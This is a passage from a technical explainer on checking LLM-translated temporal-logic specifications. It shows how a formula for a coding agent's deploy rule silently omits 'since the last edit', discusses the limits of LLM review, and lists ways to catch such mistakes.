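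| 3 | The reviewer has approved, and `Deploy` releases the program. | false | true |

This run violates the intended formula but satisfies the translated one. Every run of the faulty tree satisfies the translated formula, because `Deploy` acts only if `passed` is true. `passed` starts as false, and only a successful test run can set it to true. A successful test run also sets `everPassed` to true permanently. The checker would therefore approve the faulty tree, and its proof would be correct for the formula it received.

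An error of this kind is hard to notice because the translated formula is weaker than the intended one. Any tree that meets the intended requirement also meets the translated one, so the mistake never causes a false alarm. A reversed implication would be easier to spot. For example, G (tested → Deploy acts) requires a release whenever the current version has passed its tests, and the checker would refute it with a run in which the agent is still waiting for approval.

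Asking another language model to review the formula is a weak safeguard. When Rosa and colleagues had a model review 24 PDDL translations, it agreed with their own judgments on 13 and accepted three of the seven they considered unfaithful. Reviews can also introduce errors. When Vaccarino and colleagues had models review and rewrite their own specifications, the models broke 11.8% of the correct ones. Repairs based on fixed checks, such as comparing the number of objects in the text with the number in the file, broke only 1.3%. But those checks can miss a specification that omits part of the requirement, as the coding agent's formula omits "since the last edit".

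Sample runs, like those in the farm system, would reveal the mistake only if one of them included an edit between the tests and the release. An engineer can also write down a few runs that the requirement should forbid and test whether the formula rejects them. Or the engineer can obtain two independent translations and have a checker search for a run on which they disagree. For the two formulas above, the checker could return the three ticks in the table, and the owner could then decide, without reading any logic, whether that release should be allowed. This method misses any mistake that both translations contain.

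When a requirement stays the same from task to task, an engineer can write its formula by hand once, test it, and then use it to check every tree the language model produces. For the farm robot, staying on the field is such a requirement, but the order of tasks needs a new formula for each mission.
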